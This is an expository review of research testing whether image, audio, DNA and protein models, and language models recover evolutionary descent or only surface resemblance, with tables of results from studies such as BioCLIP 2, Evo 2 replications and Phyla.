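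The table shows the error of the resulting trees, measured by the align score, where 0 is a perfect match. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from five runs.

| Input | Average error | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 0.33 | 0.31–0.35 |
| Full pictures | 0.39 | 0.32–0.46 |
| Mathematical descriptions of the outline | 0.45 | 0.44–0.46 |
| None (random trees) | 0.66 | 0.62–0.70 |

Silhouettes did best on average, but their range overlaps with that for full pictures, so they may not be better. It is safer to conclude that colour and surface detail added nothing measurable. Hunt and Pedersen suggest that these features may carry little information about descent in this group of beetles, or that the network failed to pick out the informative parts. The outline descriptions did worse partly because they distorted fine structures such as legs, and perhaps because the network that used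 them had less than 1/200 as many weights.

A silhouette contains only appearance, so the experiment shows that appearance alone can reveal a fair amount about descent, even in an unfamiliar group. DNA reveals far more about descent than pictures do. In *Integrating Deep Learning Derived Morphological Traits and Molecular Data for Total-Evidence Phylogenetics*, Hunt, Reyes-Hernández and colleagues (2025) built evolutionary trees of the beetle genera in the same collection. Trees based on seven genes had an average error of 0.14. Trees based on pictures had errors from 0.51 to 0.70, depending on how the team trained the network, and random trees had an error of 0.70. Adding the pictures to the genes improved the trees slightly at best.

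The worst results came from two training methods that pull every picture of a genus towards a single target point. Networks trained this way on pictures from all three subfamilies produced trees no better than random ones, while a method that compares pairs of pictures reached 0.53 with the same data. A network can thus learn to tell genera apart while losing information about which genera resemble each other.

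Hunt and colleagues call the use of such embeddings a return to phenetics, because the network cannot distinguish ancestral likeness from convergence. They cite an earlier network trained on two species of poisonous *Heliconius* butterflies, which have evolved matching warning patterns where they live side by side. The network placed butterflies near their lookalikes in the other species. They also cite work on 75 families of bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels, in which convergence caused errors in a network trained to recognise families. Training further networks to recognise larger groups, such as orders, improved the results, even for families left out of the extra training.

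Experts can also guide a model with written descriptions. In *Morphology-Aware Multimodal Representation Learning for Insect Phylogenetic Reconstruction*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a description of each of 44 genera in the rove beetle collection, covering features such as the antennae, legs and wing cases. The language model GPT-5.2 drafted the descriptions from pictures, and trained staff and specialists corrected them. The team then adapted the image model DINOv2 so that its embedding of a genus's pictures moved closer to the embedding of the genus's description.

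A tree of 44 genera can have at most 41 internal splits. The tree built from DINOv2's original embeddings typically shared 8 splits with the reference tree. Further training on the beetle pictures raised this to 9, and adding the descriptions raised it to 11. The gain is small. The network had also trained on all 44 genera, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit extends to new ones. The descriptions mention only visible features, so they gave the network no direct information about ancestry. They may have helped by leading the network to give more weight to traits that specialists consider worth describing.

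### Labels that contain the taxonomy

Liu and colleagues also tested BioCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on pictures of organisms captioned with their taxonomic classification. Its tree shared only 2 splits with the reference tree. This is surprising because taxonomic labels carry a lot of information about descent. *Beyond Family Labels* (2026), a paper on 3D reconstruction of birds' shapes, reports a correlation of 0.85 between distance in taxonomic ranks and distance on a molecular tree for one set of birds.

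A model can receive taxonomic information without arranging its embeddings to match. *Beyond Flat Labels* (2026) plots BioCLIP's embeddings of the labels, and different taxonomic levels appear mixed together. The paper uses the plot to show the advantage of a new training method, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the beetle result.

In *BIOCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained the next version, a larger model, on far more data, with 214 million pictures covering about 952,000 taxa. They report that its embeddings reflect how animals live, although the captions do not mention this. Their best-known example is Darwin's finches, a group of closely related birds from the Galápagos Islands. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the finches line up by beak size, from warbler finches, which pick small insects off leaves, to ground finches, which crack seeds.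 The original CLIP mixed some of these groups together.

Beak size is a functional trait, but here it cannot be separated from descent. As Gu and colleagues note, warbler finches belong to the oldest branch of the family, while tree finches and ground finches belong to more recent ones, so the order on the map also matches their family tree. Because beaks are also visible in photographs, the same arrangement could come from appearance, from descent as recorded in the labels, or from both. Comparing these finches with a thick-beaked seed-eater from a different family would be more informative. If the model placed that bird near the ground finches, function or appearance would have outweighed descent.

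In the second example, freshwater fish separated more clearly from other fish as the training set grew from 1 million to 214 million pictures. Habitat doesn't fully match descent, because fish have moved between the sea and fresh water many times. But most freshwater species belong to a single clade, which includes carp and catfish, so the separation may partly reflect descent. It might also reflect differences in the settings of the photographs.

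Gu and colleagues attribute these patterns to the taxonomic labels, arguing that related species usually look alike and live in similar ways. They tested part of this explanation in a smaller experiment with about 10 million pictures. Training with the full taxonomy raised accuracy at predicting the habitats of fish from about 28% to 35%. Accuracy was only 1.3 points lower when training used scientific names alone, so most of the improvement did not depend on the higher taxonomic ranks.

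Taxonomy may still have mattered, because a scientific name begins with the genus. All ground finches are called *Geospiza* and warbler finches *Certhidea*, so even the names gave the model information about which finches belong together. Another version with a separate, unrelated label for each taxon did worse on every task, but Gu and colleagues attribute this partly to how hard it is to train a classifier with so many categories. DINOv2, which had no labels, reached 37.4% on the habitat task, close to the 39.8% of the full BioCLIP 2. A model can evidently get much of what it needs to predict a fish's habitat from the fish's appearance.

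The labels had a clearer effect within species. A young bird can look very different from an adult, and a male from a female, but they share a label. Gu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on BioCLIP 2's embeddings of juveniles and tested whether it could recognise adults of the same species. The classifier did better as BioCLIP 2 was trained on more pictures, and juveniles also became easier to tell from adults.

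The loss function shows how both can happen. Let $z$ be the embedding of a picture, $c_k$ the embedding of label $k$, $s$ the correct label and $\tau$ a scaling constant. The loss for the picture is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot c_s/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z\cdot c_k/\tau)}$$

The picture affects this formula only through its products with the labels. Suppose the difference between a juvenile and an adult is a vector $\delta$ at right angles to every label, so that $\delta\cdot c_k = 0$. Adding $\delta$ to $z$ then changes neither the products nor the loss, so training creates no pressure to remove the difference. Gu and colleagues prove an approximate version of this result for small differences, and they find that real differences move closer to right angles with the labels as the training data grow. One embedding can therefore group animals by kind in some directions and record how they look in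 others. The proof explains why this arrangement can survive training, but not why the difference between juveniles and adults becomes clearer.

### Animal sounds

*Phylogenetic signal in marine mammal and bird vocalizations* (Rincón Yepes, 2026) applied the same kind of test to sound, comparing distances between species' calls with the time since their last common ancestor. Of the models tested, AST had learned to tag everyday sounds, CLAP to match sounds with written descriptions, and BirdNET to name about 6,000 bird species. BEATs-bio is a general audio model adapted to animal recordings. The baseline was a set of simple measurements of the sound spectrum. The table gives the correlations.

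| Model | 32 marine mammals | The 26 whales and dolphins among them | 20 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple measurements | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| AST | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| CLAP | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| BEATs-bio | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| BirdNET | not tested | not tested | 0.36 |

The trained models did much better than the simple measurements, but the tree Rincón Yepes built from CLAP's embeddings first split low-pitched species from high-pitched ones. It grouped bearded seals and harp seals with the baleen whales, which include humpbacks and blue whales. The whale closest to the bearded seal was the northern right whale, although their lineages split about 90 million years ago. Leopard seals and Weddell seals, which split only 10 million years ago, were far apart. The bearded seal and the right whale may have evolved similar calls, but Rincón Yepes cautions that low-frequency recordings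 in this archive also share technical limitations that could make them sound alike.

Pitch could explain some of the correlation with descent, because related species are often similar in size, and larger animals tend to make lower sounds. Rincón Yepes tested this by controlling for each species' dominant frequency, and CLAP's correlation fell only from 0.410 to 0.404. However, the frequency measurements look unreliable. Spinner dolphins, narwhals and two other species are listed at exactly 60 Hz, and common and striped dolphins at 180 Hz, but dolphins whistle at thousands of hertz. Mains electricity in North America alternates at 60 Hz, and 180 Hz is three times that, so the figures probably reflect electrical hum in the recordings. Rincón Yepes marks the 60 Hz values as likely underestimates and attributes them to low sampling rates. Either way, controlling for these numbers would not remove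 the effect of the animals' actual pitch.

A model could also match the tree partly by grouping recordings with similar background noise, because recordings of related species often came from the same expeditions. Differences in sampling rate, which reflect differences in equipment, correlate at 0.36 with distance on the tree. Rincón Yepes argues that correlations near 0.8 among whales and dolphins are too high for recording differences to explain. But 120 of the 325 pairs in that group compare a baleen whale with a toothed whale, and all 120 have the same distance on the tree. A model that only separated deep-voiced baleen whales from the rest could achieve a fairly high correlation without getting the finer relationships right.

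The bird recordings, which came from a different source, a public website, also gave a clear correlation. This correlation depended mostly on differences between orders, such as doves and cuckoos. Among the 11 perching birds in the sample, the correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.27, and none was statistically significant. With so few species, the test could easily have missed a weak signal. Many perching birds also learn their songs from other birds, so songs can change without genetic change, which makes similar songs less reliable evidence of descent.

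BirdNET, the bird specialist, did no better than the general models. Training to tell species apart may have removed some of the likeness between relatives, as it seems to have done for the beetle genera. BirdNET's design and narrower training data could also be responsible. With only 20 species, the differences between the trained models were not statistically significant. Rincón Yepes proposes training AST further on species names and checking whether its correlation with the tree falls, to test the effect of the labels without changing the design.

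## Do models of DNA and protein sequences recover descent?

Models of DNA and protein sequences recover some information about descent, but usually less than biologists' standard methods recover from the same sequences. Unlike networks trained on photographs, these models receive the evidence biologists use to infer descent. Biologists line up corresponding stretches from different species and compare them letter by letter, whereas most sequence models process one sequence at a time and never make that comparison directly.

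### How sequence models learn

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, and a protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write with 20 letters. The DNA model Evo 2 learns by predicting the next letter. It gives each of the four letters a probability, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the letter that follows. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025) reports training on 9.3 trillion letters and describes versions with 7 billion and 40 billion weights. Many protein models instead learn by filling in amino acids hidden during training.

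Information about ancestry should help with both tasks, although neither explicitly involves it. Related species inherit similar genes and also tend to encode proteins in similar ways. For example, several three-letter sequences in DNA stand for the same amino acid, and related species often prefer the same ones. A model that can tell from the first few thousand letters what sort of bacterium the DNA comes from can use what it learned from that bacterium's relatives.

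Suppose that G and C make up 70% of the DNA in half of the bacteria in a training set, and 30% in the other half. A model that does not distinguish the two halves does best by giving each letter a probability of 25%, for an average loss of 2 bits per letter. A model that distinguishes them can give the two common letters 35% each and the two rare ones 15% each, which lowers the loss to 1.88 bits. This reduction depends on letter frequencies rather than ancestry. Distantly related bacteria can have the same frequencies, and grouping them together would lower the loss just as much as grouping close relatives.

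### The tree of life in Evo 2

In 2025 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reported that distances between Evo 2's embeddings of bacteria closely follow the bacterial family tree. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* describes an independent attempt to reproduce this result in four and a half days on one graphics processor.

The replicators studied 2,458 species of bacteria. For each species, they ran several 4,000-letter stretches of DNA, about 5% of the genome in total, through the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights. They averaged the activations in layer 24 of 32 over the last 2,000 letters of each stretch, so that the model always had some preceding DNA as context. They then averaged over the stretches to get one embedding per species.

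They then measured distance in three ways. The first, cosine distance, depends on the angle between two embeddings. The second links each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measures the shortest path through those links. This helps if the species lie along a curve, because two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. The third measures distances in a fitted subspace of ten dimensions.

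| Distance | Correlation with the tree, replication | Correlation with the tree, Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.105 | 0.80 |
| Along the neighbour graph | 0.379 | 0.78 |
| In the fitted subspace | 0.504 | 0.98 |

The first row gives rank correlations and the other two give ordinary ones. All three replication figures are positive, so the replicators consider the basic finding confirmed. But distances in the subspace account for 96% of the variation in tree distance when the correlation is 0.98, and 25% when it is 0.504.

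Goodfire tested the subspace on whole clades it had held out, about 20% of the species, while the replicators tested it on the same species they had used to fit it. This difference should have favoured the replication, and it can't explain the gap in the first row, because cosine distance involves no fitting.

The replicators think the choice of species is the most likely reason their result differed from Goodfire's. Their species came from three files of Evo 2's training data and cover 2.3% of the roughly 107,000 species on the reference tree, and some lineages may be heavily overrepresented. Goodfire reports only that it used more than 2,400 species, which may have been spread more evenly. Its post also leaves out several details of the method, and the replicators had to fix a number of bugs in their own code. Until someone runs both procedures on the same species, 0.98 is best treated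 as one team's result on one sample.

According to the write-up, one of Evo 2's training sets contains text tags, about every 131,000 letters, that state the organism's classification. The replicators wanted to keep these tags out of the sequences they tested, since a tag would give away the answer. But if Evo 2 learned from the tags during training, its groups may be partly based on taxonomic labels, as BioCLIP's may be.

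### What is left after averaging

Averaging over thousands of letters could also turn a measure of descent into a measure of composition, meaning how often each letter or short run of letters occurs. Consider three short sequences:

```
1: AACCGGTT
2: AACCGGTA
3: TTGGCCAA
```

Sequences 1 and 2 match at seven of the eight positions, and sequences 1 and 3 match at none. But sequences 1 and 3 both contain two of each letter, so a method that averages over positions will give them identical representations and place sequence 2 further from both.

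*Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) describes running into this problem while building a model that infers trees. Let $x_{il}$ be the embedding of the letter at position $l$ in species $i$, and let $L$ be the length of the sequences. Early in training, $x_{il}$ may represent nothing but the letter itself. The average $\frac{1}{L}\sum_l x_{il}$ then contains only the letter frequencies, which are nearly the same for every species in the data. The solution is to compare species at each position before averaging. In simplified form, the similarity of species $i$ and $j$ becomes

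$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} x_{il}\cdot x_{jl}$$

If the embeddings of the four letters are orthogonal unit vectors, $s_{ij}$ is the fraction of positions at which the two species have the same letter. This change was crucial to the model's performance.

The Evo 2 embeddings can't be compared at corresponding positions, because the stretches come from different places in each genome. Evo 2's activations depend on the preceding letters as well as the current one, so their average can reflect more than single-letter frequencies. It might reflect which short runs of letters are common, or which codons the genome prefers for each amino acid. Relatives tend to be similar in these traits, but distant lineages can also converge on them. Grouping genomes by them would be a form of phenetics.

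The same doubt applies to a result for another DNA model, reported in *GENERator* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The model's embeddings of stretches from random places in the genomes of animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells formed clear clusters that matched six taxonomic groups. Because the stretches were not expected to correspond to each other, Wu and colleagues infer that the model had picked up deep signs of relatedness across the whole genome. But when no stretches correspond, composition is the most obvious thing that relatives could still share. Stretches of 96,000 letters also separated the groups better than stretches of 16,000, as expected if composition were responsible, since a longer sample gives a more accurate estimate of a genome's frequencies. Larger models separated the groups better too, which composition explains less easily.

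### Short-word counts and random weights

Civale and colleagues compared DNA models with counts of six-letter runs on 57 tasks. Their comparison shows how much can be achieved using composition. The scoring scale goes from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers.

| Model | Tasks on which the counts beat the embedding | Average change in score when the embedding is added to the counts | Share of the embedding predictable from the counts |
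|---|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | 13 | +0.072 | 51% |
| Caduceus | 26 | +0.022 | 71% |
| HyenaDNA | 40 | −0.016 | 75% |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 | −0.034 | 19% |
| Evo 2 (1 billion weights) | 52 | −0.075 | 17% |

Evo 2 did worst, scoring below simple counts on 52 of the 57 tasks. However, its embedding may not be mostly composition, since a linear formula could predict only 17% of the variation in the average embedding number from the counts (last column). The rest may be a more complicated function of composition or something else, but it did not help with these tasks.

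The tasks concern what a piece of DNA does, not which species are related, so the study doesn't show why Evo 2's distances match the tree. It also used the last layer of a smaller version of Evo 2 than the replication did. Averaging seems to work poorly for this model, since taking the largest value of each activation instead raised its mean score from 0.245 to 0.295.

Civale and colleagues shuffled sequences without changing any six-letter count, then fitted a new classifier to them. The average score fell by 0.079 for NTv3, 0.030 for HyenaDNA and 0.013 for DNABERT-2. NTv3's embedding therefore contains useful information about letter order over distances longer than six letters. They report no such test for Evo 2. Shuffling the bacterial genomes in this way would be a good test of the composition objection. If the distances matched the tree just as well after shuffling, composition would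 be enough to explain the match.

Some of what an embedding contains may not come from training. *Tokenization to Transfer* compared seven DNA models with randomly weighted copies on 52 tasks and found the copies surprisingly hard to beat. An untrained network's average activation still depends on its input, so it will also reflect the sequence's composition. How much training helped depended on how the model divided its input. Models that read DNA in chunks of varying length gained from training, while untrained models that read single letters often did as well as larger trained models that read longer chunks. These tasks did not test descent either, but an untrained copy of Evo 2 would be a useful control for the correlation with the tree.

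### Rebuilding trees from protein embeddings

A correlation between distances is a loose test of descent, as the whale recordings showed. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*. They used neighbor-joining to build a tree from the embeddings of each set of proteins, then compared it with a reference tree. The baseline was the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences have different letters.

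They used 1,533 trees from TreeBase, a collection of trees from published studies, and 9,586 trees of animal gene families from TreeFam. The table gives the normalised Robinson–Foulds distance, so lower is better. Phyla is the team's own model.

| Method | TreeBase | TreeFam |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment followed by standard tree-building | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Phyla | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Count of differing letters | 0.75 | 0.75 |
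| ProGen2-Large | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| ESM2 (650 million weights) | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| ESM3 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Evo 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

On TreeBase, all eight existing models tested did worse than counting the differences between sequences. On TreeFam, six of the eight did better than the count, so the paper's general statement that existing models fail to outperform it is too strong. Evo 2 did worse than the count on both collections, but it was trained on DNA, so a protein benchmark may not be a fair test of it. Size didn't help much, and the largest version of ProGen2, with 6.4 billion weights, did clearly worse than the version with 2.7 billion.

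Tule, Foley and Bodén (2025), in *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared distances between embeddings with distances on standard trees for 114 protein families and found that the two generally agreed, most of all for the largest version of ESM2. Amino acid composition does not fully explain this agreement. In ESM2's early layers, the distances mainly followed how often each amino acid occurred, but in later layers they followed composition less and the trees more. Swapping amino acids around within each protein, which leaves composition unchanged, significantly reduced the match with the trees.

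The two papers disagree mostly because they measured different things. Tule and colleagues found that the models captured broad relationships better than close ones. They also checked whether a protein's five nearest neighbours in ESM2's embedding were its five closest relatives on the tree. In families whose sequences line up with few gaps, all five matched for less than 5% of proteins, and four of the five matched for another 17%. Most splits in a large tree concern close relatives, so a model can get the overall pattern of distances right and still produce a tree with a high Robinson–Foulds distance.

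Tule and colleagues also fitted a probe to predict tree distance in the families where each model already did best. ESM2's distances usually matched the tree most closely when the researchers kept only the 10% of neurons that mattered most to the probe, rather than the whole embedding. But they chose those neurons using the same trees they tested against, and the useful neurons differed from family to family, so a biologist who wanted the tree of a new family would not know which neurons to keep.

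### Training a model to get trees right

Phyla differs from the other models in two ways. It processes all the proteins in a set together, so it can compare them, and it trains on trees instead of missing letters. Its training program repeatedly picks four proteins, $i$, $j$, $k$ and $l$, and adds up the embedding distances $D$ for each way of dividing them into pairs:

$$x_1 = D_{ij}+D_{kl}, \qquad x_2 = D_{ik}+D_{jl}, \qquad x_3 = D_{il}+D_{jk}$$

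By the four-point rule, the smallest sum should belong to the true pairing. The quartet loss turns the sums into probabilities, with a constant $T$ that controls how sharply they differ:

$$p_m = \frac{e^{-x_m/T}}{e^{-x_1/T}+e^{-x_2/T}+e^{-x_3/T}}$$

The loss is $-\ln p_m$ for the true pairing. (The paper prints the formula without the minus signs, but the method works only if the smallest sum gets the highest probability.) For the four species in the earlier example, the sums were 12 for the true pairing and 14 for each of the others. With $T = 1$, the true pairing gets 79% probability and the loss is 0.24. If a model's distances instead gave 14 for the true pairing, 12 for one wrong pairing and 14 for the other, the true pairing would get 11% and the loss would be 2.24. Training therefore adjusts the embeddings until the true pairing has the smallest sum.

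Phyla has only 24 million weights, but it beat every existing model on both collections of trees. Its error was 5% lower than the next-best model's on TreeBase and 13% lower on TreeFam, which averages to the 9% the paper reports.

The paper's other headline figure, a 23% gain, comes from sorting microbes. Ektefaie and colleagues took 50 groups of ten related organisms, averaged each organism's embedding over 120 proteins, and used a standard algorithm to sort the 500 organisms into 50 clusters. They scored the clusters on homogeneity, which is 1 if no cluster mixes organisms from different groups. When each group was a species, Phyla scored 0.98 and the best rival 0.75, but those scores came from a single sample. Over five samples, Phyla averaged 0.98 and the best rivals 0.85. When the groups were classes, which are much broader than species, Phyla led by only 0.69 to 0.67.

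To test what the quartet loss contributed, the team trained the same design to fill in hidden amino acids instead. Its tree error rose from 0.73 to 0.83 on TreeBase and from 0.58 to 0.79 on TreeFam, so the loss clearly mattered for building trees. It mattered much less for sorting species, where the version trained on hidden amino acids still averaged 0.94. Most of Phyla's advantage there probably comes from processing the organisms together. *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* also concludes that modelling sequences well is not enough to recover deep ancestry. Of its two protein models, the one that was better at recovering branching placed its embeddings in hyperbolic space, where room grows rapidly with distance from the centre, as the number of branches does in a tree.

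The classical method remains more accurate than Phyla, by a wide margin on TreeFam. It uses one program to align the sequences and another to find a likely tree. By the figures in the table, Phyla closes about a third of the gap between the best existing model and the classical method on TreeBase, and about a quarter on TreeFam, though Ektefaie and colleagues write that it closes about half. Phyla is much faster. It took less than an hour for both collections, while the classical method took about 2 hours for one and 66 for the other. The comparison may overstate the classical method's accuracy, because biologists usually infer the reference trees with similar programs.

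One of Phyla's more surprising results looks like grouping by resemblance. Ektefaie and colleagues used Phyla to build a tree of life from 16 proteins found in ribosomes, the structures that make proteins in cells. The tree separated two members of Lokiarchaeota, a lineage of archaea (single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria). It placed the one with a ribosomal protein called S3 among bacteria that also have S3, and the one without it among archaea that also lack it. The team suggests that the split may reflect adaptation to different environments. But an old protein that two lineages both kept is an ancestral similarity, which is not evidence of close kinship, and separate lineages can lose the same protein.

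### What an alignment provides

Phyla's training distances came directly from aligned sequences, not from trees. For 3,321 sets of related proteins, the team calculated the share of aligned positions at which each pair of sequences matched. They also tried distances from trees built on the same alignments, and the errors on both benchmarks stayed the same to two decimal places. The quartet loss uses distances only to decide which pairing is correct, and the two kinds of distance will usually give the same answer. They give different answers when rates of change are very unequal and many changes are hidden, as in the DNA example where the four-point rule gave the wrong tree. Phyla therefore learned to imitate overall similarity between aligned sequences, without correction for hidden changes.

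But similarity between aligned sequences already contains a good deal of biological judgment. Take two versions of a short stretch of protein, MKTAYIA and MKAYIA. Compared from the left, they match only at the first two letters. An alignment program adds a gap where one version seems to have lost a letter:

```
MKTAYIA
MK-AYIA
```

Now they match at six positions. Each column of an alignment is a claim that its letters descend from the same letter in a common ancestor. Biologists call this correspondence homology, and it also lets them compare a bone in a lungfish's fin with one in a cow's leg. Someone who gives a model an alignment has already specified which parts correspond by descent.

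*Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships* (Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol, 2022) studies a model of this kind, MSA Transformer. Like other protein models, it learns to fill in hidden amino acids, but its input is a whole alignment. In each column, it computes attention scores, which determine how much each sequence contributes to the model's processing of the others. Lupo and colleagues fitted a simple formula to predict from these scores what share of letters differ between two sequences. For sequences left out of the fitting, the formula explained more than 84% of the variation in each of the 15 protein families tested. A single formula fitted to 12 families also worked reasonably well on the other three. A copy of the network with random weights did far worse, so most of this ability came from training.

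"Phylogenetic relationships" in the paper's title means these counts of differing letters, which anyone can get directly from an alignment. The result shows that such counts help the model fill in missing letters, but not that the model can distinguish inherited similarity from convergence.

Another experiment in the same paper tests more directly whether the model separates causes. Two positions in a protein may change together because they touch when the protein folds, so a change in one favours a matching change in the other. They may also appear to change together only because related proteins inherited both letters from the same ancestor. Lupo and colleagues generated artificial alignments with and without a family tree, then predicted which positions were linked by contact. Adding the tree made the predictions worse, but the decline was two to three times as large for a standard statistical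 method as for MSA Transformer. The model had learned, at least in part, to discount correlations that come from shared ancestry.

Giving a model an alignment doesn't always help. Tule and colleagues found that when alignments had many gaps, ESM2, which reads one unaligned protein at a time, matched standard trees better than MSA Transformer, which reads aligned sequences. But ESM2 had 15 billion weights and MSA Transformer only 100 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the alignment.

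### Related species are not independent evidence

Shared ancestry also affects how much these models can learn from their data. In 1985 Felsenstein warned biologists against treating species as independent data points. Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) retells his example and applies it to sequence models. Suppose a biologist measures 200 species that descend from just two ancestors, each of which gave rise to 100 identical species. The biologist has only two independent observations. If the two ancestors happened to differ in both body size and tooth shape, those traits would seem correlated across 200 species.

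Arcadia Science estimated how much this matters for the proteins of vertebrates. For each family tree of proteins, let $p_i$ be protein $i$'s share of the total length of the outermost branches. The effective number of proteins is then

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Four proteins count as four if their outer branches are equally long, but as about two if two of the branches are long and the other two have almost no length. By this measure, 4.2 million proteins counted as about 1.8 million. The true number is probably lower, because the formula ignores the inner branches, which represent history that whole groups share. In Felsenstein's example, the formula would give 200 instead of two if all 200 species had equally short outer branches.

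A model trained on DNA or protein sequences can do well by recalling a close relative of the sequence it is given. Arcadia Science cites tests of the protein model ProGen3, in which versions trained with loose or strict removal of near-duplicates had to predict new sequences. The loosely filtered version always did better, but its loss was only 0.076 lower on sequences that were 30% similar to the training data, compared with 0.329 lower on those that were 90% similar. Arcadia Science also cites work showing that ESM2 and ProGen2 favour proteins resembling those of species that are common in the databases.

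Arcadia Science also found that Evo 2 predicts older human genes better than younger ones, and suggests that this is because older genes have left more copies in other species for the model to learn from. But genes that have survived for a billion years may also have changed slowly, which would make them easier to predict too. The trend looks smoother than the data because each point averages genes over a 250-million-year range of ages, and each range overlaps almost completely with the next.

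Tests of these models have the same problem. The 2,458 bacteria in the Evo 2 replication form about 3 million pairs, but far fewer independent observations. This is why Goodfire's test on whole held-out clades was stricter than a test on randomly chosen species would have been.

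## Do language models infer from resemblance or from what a thing is?

Language models use both. If a prompt states that a category has some invented property, they usually infer that the category's members have it and non-members don't. But resemblance also influences them, sometimes enough to change the answer. Their judgments of harm and truth show a similar mixture.

### What counts as surface in a text

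A language model's input is text, whose surface features are the wording, how common each word is, and which words tend to appear together. Wording can mislead about kinds as easily as looks can. For example, a jellyfish is not a fish, and a koala bear is not a bear.

Researchers often measure co-occurrence by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

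$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose that out of a million sentences, 1,000 mention dolphins, 10,000 mention the ocean and 200 mention both. We would expect 10 to mention both by chance, so the PMI is $\log_2(200/10)\approx 4.3$. If 2,000 sentences mention mammals and 50 mention both mammals and dolphins, we would expect only 2 by chance, so the PMI is $\log_2(50/2)\approx 4.6$. Dolphins are mentioned with the ocean more often, but their PMI with mammals is higher.

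Word co-occurrence can carry information about kinds, because people write about what things are as well as how they look. Nava and Wyart (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that these statistics explain why language models arrange concepts in hierarchies. A model could place dolphins among mammals from these statistics without representing evolutionary descent.

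### Does a new property follow the category or the resemblance?

*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) asked four small models questions such as whether robins are "daxable" (an invented property) given that birds are.

The questions covered 1,281 everyday things in 44 categories. For each category, the researchers chose as many non-members as members, half of them the most similar to the category and half the least similar. They used two measures of similarity, one based on the contexts in which words appear and the other, SPoSE, based on people's choices of the odd one out among three things. By SPoSE, a bee is more similar to birds (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

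The table gives the results for the pairs chosen with SPoSE. Its last two columns concern an intervention on the models' activations.

| Model | Answers that followed the category | Correlation of "yes" with similarity | Intervention worked, all pairs | Intervention worked, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 0.59 | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 0.62 | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0.68 | 80% | 63% |
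| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 0.65 | 85% | 67% |

The correlations exaggerate the role of resemblance. Members of a category tend to resemble it, so a model that relied only on category membership would also show a positive correlation. But the models were more inclined to say "yes" to similar things even when members and non-members were considered separately. On average they favoured "yes" for dissimilar members, but they rarely favoured it for similar non-members, although Llama 3 did so for the pairs chosen with SPoSE.

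To find out how the models reached their answers, the researchers searched for a small set of directions in the activations that represented the judgment "B is a kind of A". Copying the activations along these directions from a question about birds and robins into one about fruit and puppies should change the answer from "no" to "yes". This worked for most pairs, but less often when resemblance and category conflicted. The success rate fell much less when similarity was measured by word contexts, from 86–90% to 81–85%.

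Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models. Their evidence also fits a simpler explanation, in which the directions encode a single judgment of category membership that is often wrong for misleading pairs, such as birds and bees. Either way, resemblance affects the judgment before the model answers.

People show a similar effect. In 1998 the psychologist Steven Sloman found that people extend properties more readily from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even when they agree that both are birds.

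### Categories learned from invented words

Researchers rarely know what a model has already read about real animals. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing eight things with made-up names and properties. They arranged the eight in a tree that splits in two at three levels, and gave each branching point two properties shared by everything below it. The closest pairs therefore had six of these properties in common, the next closest four, and the rest two.

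The team wrote these facts as ordinary sentences and mixed them into the training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models, where they made up about 2–4% of the text. No sentence named a category. One thing also had an extra property $P$, which the text never mentioned for its closest relative $E$. Things elsewhere in the tree had extra properties $C_i$ of their own. The team then measured

$$\log p(P\mid E)-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_i \log p(C_i\mid E)$$

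This number is positive if the model more strongly expects $E$ to have the extra property of its closest relative than those of its distant relatives. It became positive during training, and the difference disappeared when the team left out the shared properties. The team also recovered the whole tree by clustering OLMo 2's activations, but only after the model had read the invented facts.

But this tree has no equivalent of a dolphin, because the things that share the most properties are always the closest relatives. A pheneticist who counted shared properties would therefore draw the same tree. The experiment shows that predicting the next word is enough to make a model generalise from patterns of shared properties, but not what the model would do if those patterns conflicted with a common origin.

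Larger models generalised less along the tree when given the same data. They also memorised the individual facts faster, which may have made learning the groups less useful. Longer training on other text beforehand made generalisation stronger.

Sobotka and colleagues could override the groups their models had learned by repeatedly listing properties that grouped the invented things differently in the prompt. Real categories seem harder to override. *LECAT* (2026), a study of how models learn categories from their training text, finds that models of every size struggle to adjust the features they produce when the context contradicts the usual ones. A model has probably read about familiar categories far more often than the team's models read about the invented things. *LECAT* also finds that high pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a category and a feature goes with better learning,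 but only in larger models.

### Compactness and typical members

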